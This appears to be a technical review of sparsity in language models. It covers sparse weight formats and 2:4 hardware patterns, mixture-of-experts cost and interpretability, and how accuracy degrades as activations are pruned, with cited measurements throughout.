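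A matrix row of 4,096 weights, at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits to store in full. If half the weights are zero, the usual sparse format stores only the other 2,048, each with a 16-bit column number. That takes 2,048 × 32 bits, which is also 65,536, so the sparse format saves no memory.

In general, if a share d of the weights is nonzero, each weight takes v bits and each position takes i bits, then

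size relative to the full matrix = d × (v + i) / v

The sparse version is smaller only when the share of zeros is above i / (v + i). *MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) gives similar formulas for several formats. The table applies them to different ways of recording positions, ignoring small fixed overheads.

| Record of positions | Size at 50% zeros, 16-bit weights | Break-even, 16-bit weights | Break-even, 4-bit weights |
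|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per nonzero weight | 150% | 67% zeros | 89% zeros |
| 16 bits per nonzero weight | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 bits per nonzero weight | 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 bits per nonzero weight | 62.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 bit for every position | 56% | 6% | 25% |

Four bits are too few to number thousands of columns, so Macko and Boža record each nonzero weight's distance from the previous one. If the distance is more than 16, they store an extra zero in between, which raises the break-even point slightly, to about 22%.

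The last column matters because many people already run models with 4-bit weights. Quantization shrinks the weights but not the record of their positions, a problem that *UnionSparse* (2026) describes as still open. The positions take up little space when almost all weights are zero. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, as in OpenAI's sparsest models, 16-bit weights and their 16-bit positions take up only 0.2% of the full size.

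### Scattered weights on hardware built for blocks

Most of a modern GPU's arithmetic happens in tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. According to Gao and colleagues, the tensor cores on NVIDIA's H100 perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program that can't use the tensor cores therefore has to skip about 94% of the multiplications to match the speed of one that can. In Gao and colleagues' tests, avoiding the tensor cores was faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero.

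Skipping whole blocks doesn't help much either, because scattered zeros rarely fill a block. If 90% of weights are zero at random, only about one 8-by-8 block in 850 is completely empty. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match a dense one, because it would need wiring to carry any weight to any multiplier, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

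When a model generates text for one user, reading the weights takes most of the time, so storing them in a compact format can speed up the model even if the arithmetic is inefficient. Macko and Boža pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B and ran it on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The model shrank from 13.6 to 8.9 gigabytes and its speed rose from 67 to 99 tokens a second, a speedup of about 1.5 times. The format's theoretical limit is 1.6 times.

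The H100 has much faster memory, so unpacking the positions can take longer than reading the weights. Lu and colleagues report that no earlier program for scattered weights beat ordinary dense multiplication on such GPUs at 50% sparsity. Their program did so for batches of 16 and 32 by rearranging the weights to fit a regular pattern that the tensor cores support. It was still slower than dense multiplication when processing prompts, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

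### What 2:4 sparsity promises

That pattern is called 2:4. In an N:M pattern, at most N of every M consecutive values are nonzero, so 2:4 keeps two of every four. NVIDIA's GPUs have supported it since 2020, and some AMD and Meta chips now do too. The tensor core receives the two kept weights with a 2-bit position for each, selects the two matching inputs, and skips the other two multiplications. This can at most double the speed of the multiplication.

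In 2:4 sparsity, which keeps two of every four weights, storing the positions of the kept weights adds one bit per original weight. With 8-bit weights, the total is 4 + 1 = 5 bits per original weight, the same as a dense matrix with 5-bit weights. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, calculates the error from each method when the weights follow a bell curve. Rounding every weight to 5 bits gives an error of 5.5%. Dropping the smaller two of every four gives 36%, and storing the other two more precisely doesn't reduce it. Dense quantization would have to go below 3 bits to cause as much error.

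Qin also measured Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 using vLLM. The 2:4 version was Sparse-Llama, which other researchers had pruned and then retrained on 13 billion tokens.

| Version | Weights in memory | Prompt tokens per second | Generated tokens per second, 1 request | Generated tokens per second, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 GiB | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 9.3 GiB | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 |
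| Dense, 8-bit | 8.5 GiB | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 |
| 2:4, 8-bit | 6.1 GiB | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 |

With 16-bit weights, 2:4 sparsity gave no useful speedup and made single requests slower. This was partly due to poor software, since NVIDIA's own library did better on the same GPU. Switching to dense 8-bit weights saved more memory and was much faster. Adding 2:4 sparsity to the 8-bit model made it 27% faster at processing prompts and 16–18% faster at generating text, without significantly changing its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

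I think this largely settles that quantization should come first, with 2:4 sparsity worth considering once the hardware has no faster format with fewer bits. On the H100, that happens at 8 bits. The remaining gain from 2:4 sparsity, unlike the gain from the activation sparsity in the previous section, remains when requests are batched, because every request uses the same zeros.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

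The speedup is useful only if the model still works. When Qin pruned the 8-bit model to 2:4 without retraining, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 55% to 3%. Qin then retrained a 16-bit version on 1 billion tokens. Judged by perplexity alone, this version seemed to have recovered, scoring 8.19 compared with Sparse-Llama's 8.13, but it solved only 30% of the GSM8K problems, compared with Sparse-Llama's 61%. The training data also differed, so the length of training may not explain the whole gap.

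*SlideSparse* (2026) reports that 2:4 pruning cut Qwen3's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%, while milder patterns such as 6:8, which removes only a quarter of the weights, preserved it. GPUs don't support 6:8 directly, so the method spreads each block of eight weights over three 2:4 groups. The GPU then does three-quarters of the original work, but it also has to rearrange and enlarge the inputs.

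*SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) avoids that extra step by keeping some neurons dense and pruning the others to 2:4. Qwen3-32B's average score on maths, science, coding and instruction-following was 71.7 before pruning, 60.3 with all the feedforward weights in a 2:4 pattern, and 70.8 with half the neurons left dense. On a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, the half-dense version generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as the dense model. The paper reports that SlideSparse gained at most 4% in speed at the same sparsity.

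Lee and colleagues also found that 2:4 multiplication on the B200 was sometimes slower than dense multiplication for small batches, and was nearly twice as fast only for very large ones. Few people use the format, perhaps because the gains are modest and require retraining. The developers of vLLM removed support for 2:4 in 2026 because of this low usage.

### Activations in N:M patterns

The same patterns can apply to activations. In *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible N:M Activation Sparsity*, Alanova, Kazistova and colleagues (2026) compared activation sparsity with weight sparsity in four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed either the smallest activations or the smallest weights in each block, without retraining, and measured the average relative loss of accuracy on four sets of questions.

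| Pattern | Activations removed | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2:4 | 9.7% | 24.5% |
| 8:16 | 5.5% | 17.7% |

Removing activations probably works better because the choice of which to remove changes with the input. A small weight may matter a great deal for one input, and pruning removes it for all of them. The comparison somewhat understates how well weight pruning can work, because removing the smallest weights is the crudest form of it. Better methods take the inputs into account or adjust the remaining weights.

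Both patterns remove half the values, but larger blocks leave more choice about which half. Take the activations (5, 4, 3, 0.1) followed by (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A 2:4 pattern has to drop the 3 and keep the 0.3 and 0.2. A 4:8 pattern can keep 5, 4, 3 and 0.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss of accuracy fell steadily as the blocks grew:

- 2:4 lost 14.4%.
- 4:8 lost 9.3%.
- 8:16 lost 7.4%.
- 16:32 lost 5.4%, about 2.7 times less than 2:4.
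- Removing half the activations with no pattern at all lost 4.3%.

The 2.7 figure comes from this one model and questions with short answers. The damage was much worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions as it writes. Even with the best of four correction methods, an 8:16 pattern reduced Llama's score from 45% to 32%. Errors can build up over a long answer, so I would give this result more weight than the multiple-choice scores when judging a chatbot.

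### What this means for chip design

Alanova and colleagues conclude that future chips should support 8:16 activation sparsity, which keeps 8 of every 16 values. There are 12,870 ways to choose those 8, compared with 1,296 for four separate 2:4 blocks. Recording the choice takes at least 14 bits per 16 values, compared with 12 for 2:4. They estimate that adding 8:16 to a chip that already supports 2:4 would take less than 2% more area, though they call their hardware analysis rough.

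Speed is the harder problem because the chip has to choose activations again for every token. Alanova and colleagues assume that sparsity halves the data to move, that the hardware achieves 85% of this benefit, and that choosing the activations adds 30% overhead. This gives a speedup of 2 × 0.85 / 1.3, or about 1.3. They treat this number as the minimum speedup the hardware must provide and raise it to 1.6 to be safe, but their formula gives the expected speedup. They simulated the sparsity in software and did not measure speed.

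Qin timed 2:4 activations on existing GPUs, including the time spent choosing which activations to keep. With 16-bit values, they ran at 80–89% of the speed of dense 8-bit multiplication. A new activation format would therefore be worth building only if it beat quantization or added to its gains.

NVIDIA has moved towards less flexible patterns. For 4-bit values, its Blackwell GPUs require a 4:8 pattern that keeps or drops neighbouring values in pairs. Qin found that this pattern made multiplication 1.4 times as fast as dense 4-bit multiplication. But after retraining on 1 billion tokens, the model solved only 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense 4-bit model. The accuracy results are better for larger blocks with a free choice of which values to keep in each, but nobody has shown that a chip built for such blocks would be fast enough.

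### Why sparse training saves little

Training adds a further difficulty, because only two of its three large multiplications for each weight matrix use the weights, and so could need less computation when weights are zero. These two compute the layer's output and pass the error signal back to the previous layer. The third computes the gradient, which shows how each weight should change. It multiplies the layer's inputs by the error signal, and neither of these has to be sparse.

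The three take about the same amount of arithmetic, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The limit is lower for Gao and colleagues' method because their models become sparse gradually over the first half of training. On average, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero over the whole run. Skipping every zero weight in the first two would reduce the arithmetic to 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4, or half that of a dense model of the same size.

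Computing gradients only for the nonzero weights would save more. But Gao and colleagues let removed connections return, so they also need gradients for the zero weights to tell which would become large after an update. Finding the largest weights after every step also takes significant time.

Zero weights are also hard to turn into memory savings during training. Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. If the weight, its gradient and both averages take 4 bytes each, the total is 16 bytes per weight. Storing only the nonzero weights saves at most 4 of those 16 bytes. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this made training noticeably worse.

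These overheads are part of the reason their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. They suggest choosing the nonzero weights less often, or using an optimiser that stores less. Fixing the pattern in advance, as Qin did when retraining 2:4 models, removes the need to track weights that might return. But even a fixed 2:4 pattern may not speed up the backward pass, which uses the transposed matrix, because two zeros in every four entries along a row don't guarantee two in every four down a column.

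## Are mixture-of-experts models both cheaper and easier to interpret?

Scattered zeros in a network's weights or activations are hard to use to speed up computation. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem because their zeros come in whole blocks. They need far less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but just as much memory. Some evidence suggests that their neurons are easier to interpret than those of dense models, though a whole expert often performs several unrelated functions.

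### How the router chooses

The router is a small matrix with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by a token's vector h gives each expert a score. The model keeps the k experts with the highest scores and uses a softmax to turn those scores into positive weights g that add up to 1. It then runs only the chosen experts and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ gⱼ Eⱼ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

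Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 E₁(h) + 0.27 E₂(h). The other two experts do not run.

A router can send nearly all inputs to a few experts, so developers often add a load-balancing term to the loss to prevent this. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use the standard term, which is proportional to N Σ fⱼPⱼ. N is the number of experts, fⱼ is the share of inputs sent to expert j, and Pⱼ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With eight experts, N Σ fⱼPⱼ is 1 if the router treats them all equally and 8 if it always picks the same one with certainty.

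*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mixture layer is equivalent to one wide feedforward layer. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons. If the router picks two experts, the 12,288 neurons in the other six are all zero.

This suits GPUs well because the computer can identify which blocks to skip before reading their weights, and the matrices inside each chosen expert are dense, so the tensor cores can process them normally. The model is also trained with these zeros in place, so nobody has to prune a finished network and repair the damage. These advantages help explain why mixtures of experts have become what Herbst and colleagues call the dominant choice for scaling language models.

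### Less arithmetic but no less memory

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a current open model, is named for its approximate size of 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion (about 9%) are active for each token. The table compares it with two dense models, counting one multiplication and one addition per active parameter and ignoring the computation needed for attention to earlier tokens.

| Model | Operations per token | Memory for 16-bit weights |
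|---|---|---|
| Dense, 35 billion parameters | 70 billion | 70 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6 billion | 70 GB |
| Dense, 3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 6 GB |

Nearly all of that memory holds experts. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. Across all layers, the 120 unused experts hold 27 billion parameters, so all 128 hold about 29 billion of the model's 30 billion. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, pruned the neurons inside experts in six models. Removing half of the neurons cut the GPU memory in use by 36–43%. With a quarter removed, the models kept 91–98% of their performance on average, so some of this memory adds little to performance.

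Processing tokens in batches reduces the saving in memory reads. If tokens chose experts independently, 16 tokens would use about 64% of the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 64 tokens would use about 98%, so the GPU would have to read almost every weight. Each token still goes through only eight experts, so the saving in arithmetic remains, which matters most in very large batches. With 64 tokens, each expert receives only four on average, so a company needs many simultaneous requests to keep the hardware busy.

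### How sparse should routing be?

Developers have moved towards using a smaller share of the experts for each token. Mixtral 8x7B uses 25%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the open research model OLMoE use 12.5%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 6.25%. Herbst and colleagues attribute this trend to scaling laws, formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how performance changes with size and compute.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites scaling laws by Abnar et al. and Krajewski et al. as evidence that some designs with very large numbers of experts have more than is best for a given amount of compute. The best share therefore depends on the compute budget and, for anyone running the model, on available memory.

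In a small comparison by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 180 million active parameters had a perplexity of 18.4 on web text. Dense models with 124 million and 354 million parameters scored 22.8 and 17.2. The mixture came fairly close to the larger dense model while using about half as many active parameters, but it had to store roughly 500 million parameters in total.

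### Superposition in a toy mixture

Theory gives a reason to expect experts to be easier to interpret. Two features interfere only if the same expert handles both, so if a router could send them to different experts, they would no longer have to share dimensions.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by adding experts to the toy model of superposition described earlier. They gave every network 20 dimensions for 100 features, either in one dense block or divided among experts.

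| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | n/a | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network stored the most features per dimension. With more experts, the number fell towards one, at which point there is no superposition. But the dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, as expected, since it could use four or five times as many dimensions on each input. The gap narrowed with more experts, but these results don't support the paper's suggestion that mixtures can be more interpretable without performing worse.

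Less superposition also doesn't guarantee clear experts. In a larger set of runs with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature with its own direction. And the paper calls a feature "monosemantic" if it overlaps little with others, even if it is spread over several neurons, so single neurons could still be confusing to read.

### Are expert neurons clearer in real models?

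Herbst and colleagues compared real models by testing how well a classifier could detect a concept from only a few neurons. They used 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and code. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron probably responds mainly to that concept. Classifiers did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense models, and the gap was widest when they could use only one neuron. They also did better with OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, than with a dense model from the same family that has 7 billion.

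The comparison favours experts in two ways. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from any layer and any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its score was the best of 1,024 results, while a dense model's was the best of one result per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which excluded many of the tokens that could have lowered a neuron's score. inneratom-ai's check on two other mixture-of-experts models suggests that this sorting accounts for much of the apparent clarity. The experts' neurons may well be clearer, but probably by less than the scores imply.

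### Does each expert have one job?

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts, and concluded that the experts perform narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX. A second model used the descriptions to pick out text on which each expert was active. For most experts, its F1 score, the combination of precision and recall used earlier for autoencoder latents, was above 0.8.

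That score is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test examples were positive and answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a harder test in which only 15% of examples were positive, close to the share of tokens an expert receives in practice. Answering "active" every time on that test scores 0.26. Descriptions made with the earlier method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The harder test also used more typical examples and a stricter judge, so the drop has several causes.

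Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert usually handles a collection of unrelated topics. One expert they examined responds both to herbs and spices and to C++ preprocessor directives. They suggest that training might produce this because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. They add that load balancing might also contribute, because it forces the router to spread each topic over many experts when a training batch covers few topics.

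One test of whether each expert has a single topic used the 20 autoencoder latents that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. The latents' descriptions were sorted into about 50 groups by meaning, so an expert with one topic should have all 20 in one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 for a random selection. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having a single narrow topic. A broad field such as programming could cover several of the 50 groups, so the test is weaker evidence against broad specialisation.

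Their own method, which describes each expert one feature at a time, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Even a description that lists many topics misses much of what determines when the router selects an expert.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found a tidier pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained an autoencoder with about a million latents on a layer's output. Because that output is a sum over experts, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each latent. For 85–93% of latents in the three layers they studied, only one or two experts each supplied at least a fifth of the contribution.

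They then asked a language model what share of an expert's latents fit its apparent theme and compared this with the share among the other experts' latents.

| Expert's theme | Share of its own latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

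These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the researchers chose the four experts as examples. Another expert in the same layer combines algorithms with exercise and health. An autoencoder trained on a sum of expert outputs may also learn latents that match individual experts simply because that makes the sum easier to reconstruct.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Zhuo and colleagues measured what an expert contributes, while Lasy and colleagues measured what leads the router to choose it. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has two to four times as many experts per layer as the other two models, so its experts could have narrower roles.

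Zhou and colleagues found a similar mix of specialization and overlap when they looked at neurons. They ranked neurons by their contribution to the output on text from areas such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25% overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same area, but by only 15–24% between areas. The neurons specific to one area were concentrated in a minority of experts, and the router sent those experts more text from that area. But the same experts also held neurons for other areas, so an expert can be important for medicine without being specific to it.

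### Are experts just sorting tokens?

Sceptics suspect that experts respond mainly to surface features of text. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 tokens that its own router design most often sent to each expert. From the middle layers onwards, these are mostly punctuation, function words, numbers and fragments of words. But such lists can mislead, because common words dominate ordinary text and the lists leave out context. Zhuo and colleagues describe a latent that fires only on the "<=" in a binary search, but a list of tokens would show only the "<=" and not the binary search around it.

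Context also clearly affects which experts a token is sent to. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with unusually simple experts, 86% of the experts chosen for the same token differed between contexts. Still, much of what experts do concerns surface form. Zhuo and colleagues classified 21 of the 128 experts in one layer as handling document structure, punctuation and encoding errors.

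Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) make a deeper objection in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. It can send Java and geometry tokens to different experts only if earlier layers have already given them different vectors. The apparent specialisation therefore comes from those vectors, and understanding it is at least as hard as understanding them.

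They also took solutions to 30 contest maths problems, written by 60 different models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. When two models solved the same problem, their solutions shared about 60% of these experts, which was no more than when one model solved different problems. The writer's style seems to affect routing at least as much as the problem does. However, all the texts were mathematics, so we can infer little from this about whether mathematics and medicine use different experts.

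They also found that the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts when the model was reading a difficult exam question as when it was reading an article about Wimbledon. The experts diverged only once the model began to write an answer, so anyone monitoring a model by its routing would have to follow the whole response.

Experts can still be useful for interpretation despite this objection. Even if the router only sorts tokens that were already separable, its choices record that sorting and take no extra computation to collect. But the record is incomplete, because tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same expert. It also doesn't show what the expert does with those tokens. *Beyond Routing* (2026) found that in vision models, routing alone was a misleading guide to what experts represent.

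### Building experts to be interpretable

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model, to be interpretable. Its experts use ReLU, so most neurons are zero even inside a chosen expert, and its router favours the experts with the fewest active neurons, according to an estimate. They trained it on records of chess games, where the true position of the pieces is known. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and "reconstruction" measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons. All the models below had the same number of active parameters.

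| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Ordinary mixture (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |

The ordinary mixture provided nearly all of the gain in coverage. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, since adding ReLU without the special router gave 0.829. Monet and PEER, which use many very small experts, did worse than the dense model, even though Monet was designed to have monosemantic experts.

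Width may explain much of the improvement in coverage. The mixtures had four times as many neurons as the dense model, so there were more candidates for the best detector of each property. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53, higher than MoE-X. The practical advantage of experts is that a model this wide takes less compute to run.

### Combining expert sparsity with weight sparsity

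Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that expert sparsity could also help their weight-sparse models. Sparse weights let those models keep more units active. Using only some experts on each token might similarly let them have more nonzero weights without mixing different computations together, which could make them more capable while keeping them readable.

Researchers could test this directly by training weight-sparse models with and without experts on the same Python code, to the same loss and with the same number of nonzero weights used per token. They could then extract the smallest circuit for each of the 20 tasks and compare the number of connections. The count must include the router's connections, since a mixture could otherwise look simpler only because its router was making part of the decision. If Gao and colleagues are right, the mixtures should have smaller circuits,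 and their advantage should grow as both kinds of model gain nonzero weights.

The test would also need a third group of models that assign tokens to experts by a fixed random rule. If their circuits were just as small, the benefit would come from using fewer weights at a time. If only the learned router made circuits smaller, the way it groups tokens would matter. In every group, restoring random subsets of the deleted nodes would help check that the models used the small circuits.

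## Does accuracy fall gradually or suddenly as activations are removed?

In most tests, accuracy stays nearly level until between a quarter and a half of the activations are removed, then falls faster and faster as more are removed. It usually doesn't collapse at a single point, but going from 50% to 60% sparsity can lower accuracy more than all the earlier removals combined. Where the fall begins and how steep it is depend on the model, the task and which activations are removed.

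### Where the fall starts and how steep it is

Three numbers describe most of the curve: the sparsity at which performance first drops below 99% of the original (the critical sparsity), the slope after that point, and the sparsity at which the model does no better than guessing.

In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models at sparsity levels ten percentage points apart, using TEAL's method of zeroing small inputs to every matrix. The table gives the models' accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%.

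| Activations removed | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 59.7% | 73.0% |
| 10% | 68.1% | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| 20% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 66.8% | 59.0% | 72.1% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 58.0% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 59.7% | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| 60% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 62.5% |

Interpolating between the rows gives a critical sparsity of about 22% for Llama and 27–28% for Qwen and Mistral. The models differ much more in how fast their accuracy falls. Between 30% and 60% sparsity, Llama lost 18 points of accuracy, Qwen about 10 and Mistral 8. None had fallen to the level of guessing by 60%.

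Accuracy that starts to fall later can fall more steeply. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, Mistral dropped below 99% of its original accuracy at about 17% sparsity but had lost only 4.3 points by 60% sparsity. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama stayed above 99% of its original accuracy until about 46% sparsity but had lost 7.2 points by 60%. Comparing only critical sparsity would make Llama's result look much safer than Mistral's.

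### Critical sparsity in 13 models

Szatkowski and colleagues introduced critical sparsity to compare models on equal terms. They applied the top-p rule with the same p in every feedforward layer and left attention unchanged. For each of a range of p values, they recorded the average sparsity and the accuracy on nine sets of questions on science, common sense, reading and trivia. They gave the models no worked examples.

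The table shows the average critical sparsity, in per cent, for each vector in the feedforward layer. "All inputs" means removing entries from both the input and the intermediate vector, which reduces the computation for all three matrices. The last column is for versions of the models that their developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Intermediate | All inputs | Gate | Input | Up-projection | Intermediate, instruction-tuned |
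|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 35 | 23 | 29 | 33 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 40 | 29 | 35 | 40 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 53 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 66 | 53 | 51 | 42 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 31 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 35 | 26 | 36 | 37 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 39 | 28 | 37 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 37 | 17 | 42 | 29 | 44 |
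| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 41 | 26 | 40 | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71 | 50 | 40 | 39 | 43 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 52 | 37 | 48 | 43 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72 | 55 | 48 | 47 | 52 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 59 | 40 | 54 | 52 | 69 |

The intermediate vector tolerated the most sparsity in every model. Larger models generally tolerated more, though Qwen2.5 3B tolerated more than the 7B model. The researchers suggest this is partly because depth and width don't always increase together in Qwen models. The 7B model has fewer but much wider layers than the 3B model.

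At their respective critical sparsities, Gemma 3 27B keeps a smaller share of its neurons active than the 1B model but a larger number, about 345,000 per token compared with about 89,000.

To look for the reason, Szatkowski and colleagues measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions they span. It is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the total. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Effective rank fell relative to the size of the vector as models grew, so larger models have more redundancy. But the gate and the intermediate vector had about the same effective rank, even though the gate tolerates far less sparsity, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

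Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because tuning the sparsity of each layer separately should give better results. The gain may be small, though. Liu and colleagues, who developed TEAL, tuned the sparsity of each matrix in Llama-3-8B. At 50% sparsity, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 62.7% to 63.4%, compared with 68.1% for the dense model.

The 99% rule is also stricter than most descriptions of these methods. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe the damage at 40–50% sparsity as minimal. Interpolating their results gives a critical sparsity for the whole model of about 28% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Llama-3-70B and 51% for Llama-2-70B. The two 70B models differ, so size isn't the only influence. Liu and colleagues note that quantization also tends to work less well on newer models, which are trained on more text.

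### Other kinds of model

Instruction tuning raised the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector in all three Llama models and in every Gemma model except the smallest, where it barely changed. It fell in four of the six Qwen models, so Szatkowski and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the effect as consistent across model families.

In a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B, the reasoning version, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, was slightly more robust on school maths problems. On a general knowledge test, its accuracy fell more steeply than the ordinary version's, because with activations removed it wrote longer answers and more of them ran past the length limit. A sharp fall in accuracy can therefore come partly from the length limit. Longer answers also mean that a sparse model may not finish any sooner, even if it takes less time per token.

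In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average critical sparsity of the experts was similar from task to task, but the critical sparsity of individual experts varied much more. The researchers think differences between tasks average out over so many experts.

The researchers also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. Its critical sparsity averaged 68% for the intermediate vector, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a very similar architecture. However, the two averages come from different sets of tasks. On the three tasks used to compare the models directly, LLaDA did only slightly better. The active neurons also changed too much between rounds for most layers to reuse the same pattern.

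### Some tasks fail much earlier

Critical sparsity also varies by task. For LLaDA's intermediate vector, it was 83% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, but only 51% on WinoGrande. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where they scored higher, but there was no clear rule. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that a threshold chosen on one kind of text may not suit another.

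Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B at 65% sparsity share a method and model, so they can be compared directly. The last column counts only accuracy above the level expected from guessing, which is taken as 50% for questions with two options, 25% for those with four, and zero for GSM8K, where the model has to write out its answer.

| Task | Dense | 65% sparse | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept above guessing |
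|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 80.8% | 77.2% | 95% | 88% |
| WinoGrande | 72.9% | 66.1% | 91% | 70% |
| HellaSwag | 82.2% | 68.9% | 84% | 77% |
| ARC Challenge | 57.7% | 43.9% | 76% | 58% |
| MMLU | 65.1% | 44.5% | 68% | 49% |
| GSM8K | 49.8% | 17.5% | 35% | 35% |

Raw accuracy understates the damage on multiple-choice tests, because even a model that can only guess gets some answers right. This also affects critical sparsity, since under the 99% rule Llama could lose about 3% of its above-chance accuracy on WinoGrande but only 1% on GSM8K.

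Even after this adjustment, accuracy fell the most on GSM8K, although Liu and colleagues kept the prompt dense for that task and removed activations only while the model was writing. On the other tasks, they made the second half of the prompt sparse. As with the N:M activation patterns discussed earlier, multiple-choice results are a poor guide to how well a sparse model will write.

### Perplexity rises faster and faster

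Perplexity doesn't have a level set by guessing among a few options, so it gives a clearer view of the slope. Xu and colleagues report these values for TEAL:

| Sparsity | Llama3-8B | Rise per ten points | Mistral-7B | Rise per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.75 | | 5.49 | |
| 25% | 6.88 | 0.05 | 5.52 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 8.34 | 0.58 | 6.00 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 11.62 | 3.28 | 6.90 | 0.90 |

Llama's perplexity rose by an average of 0.32 for every ten percentage points of sparsity up to 50%. Between 50% and 60% it rose by 3.28, about ten times as fast. Mistral's perplexity rose about nine times as fast between 50% and 60% as it had on average up to 50%.

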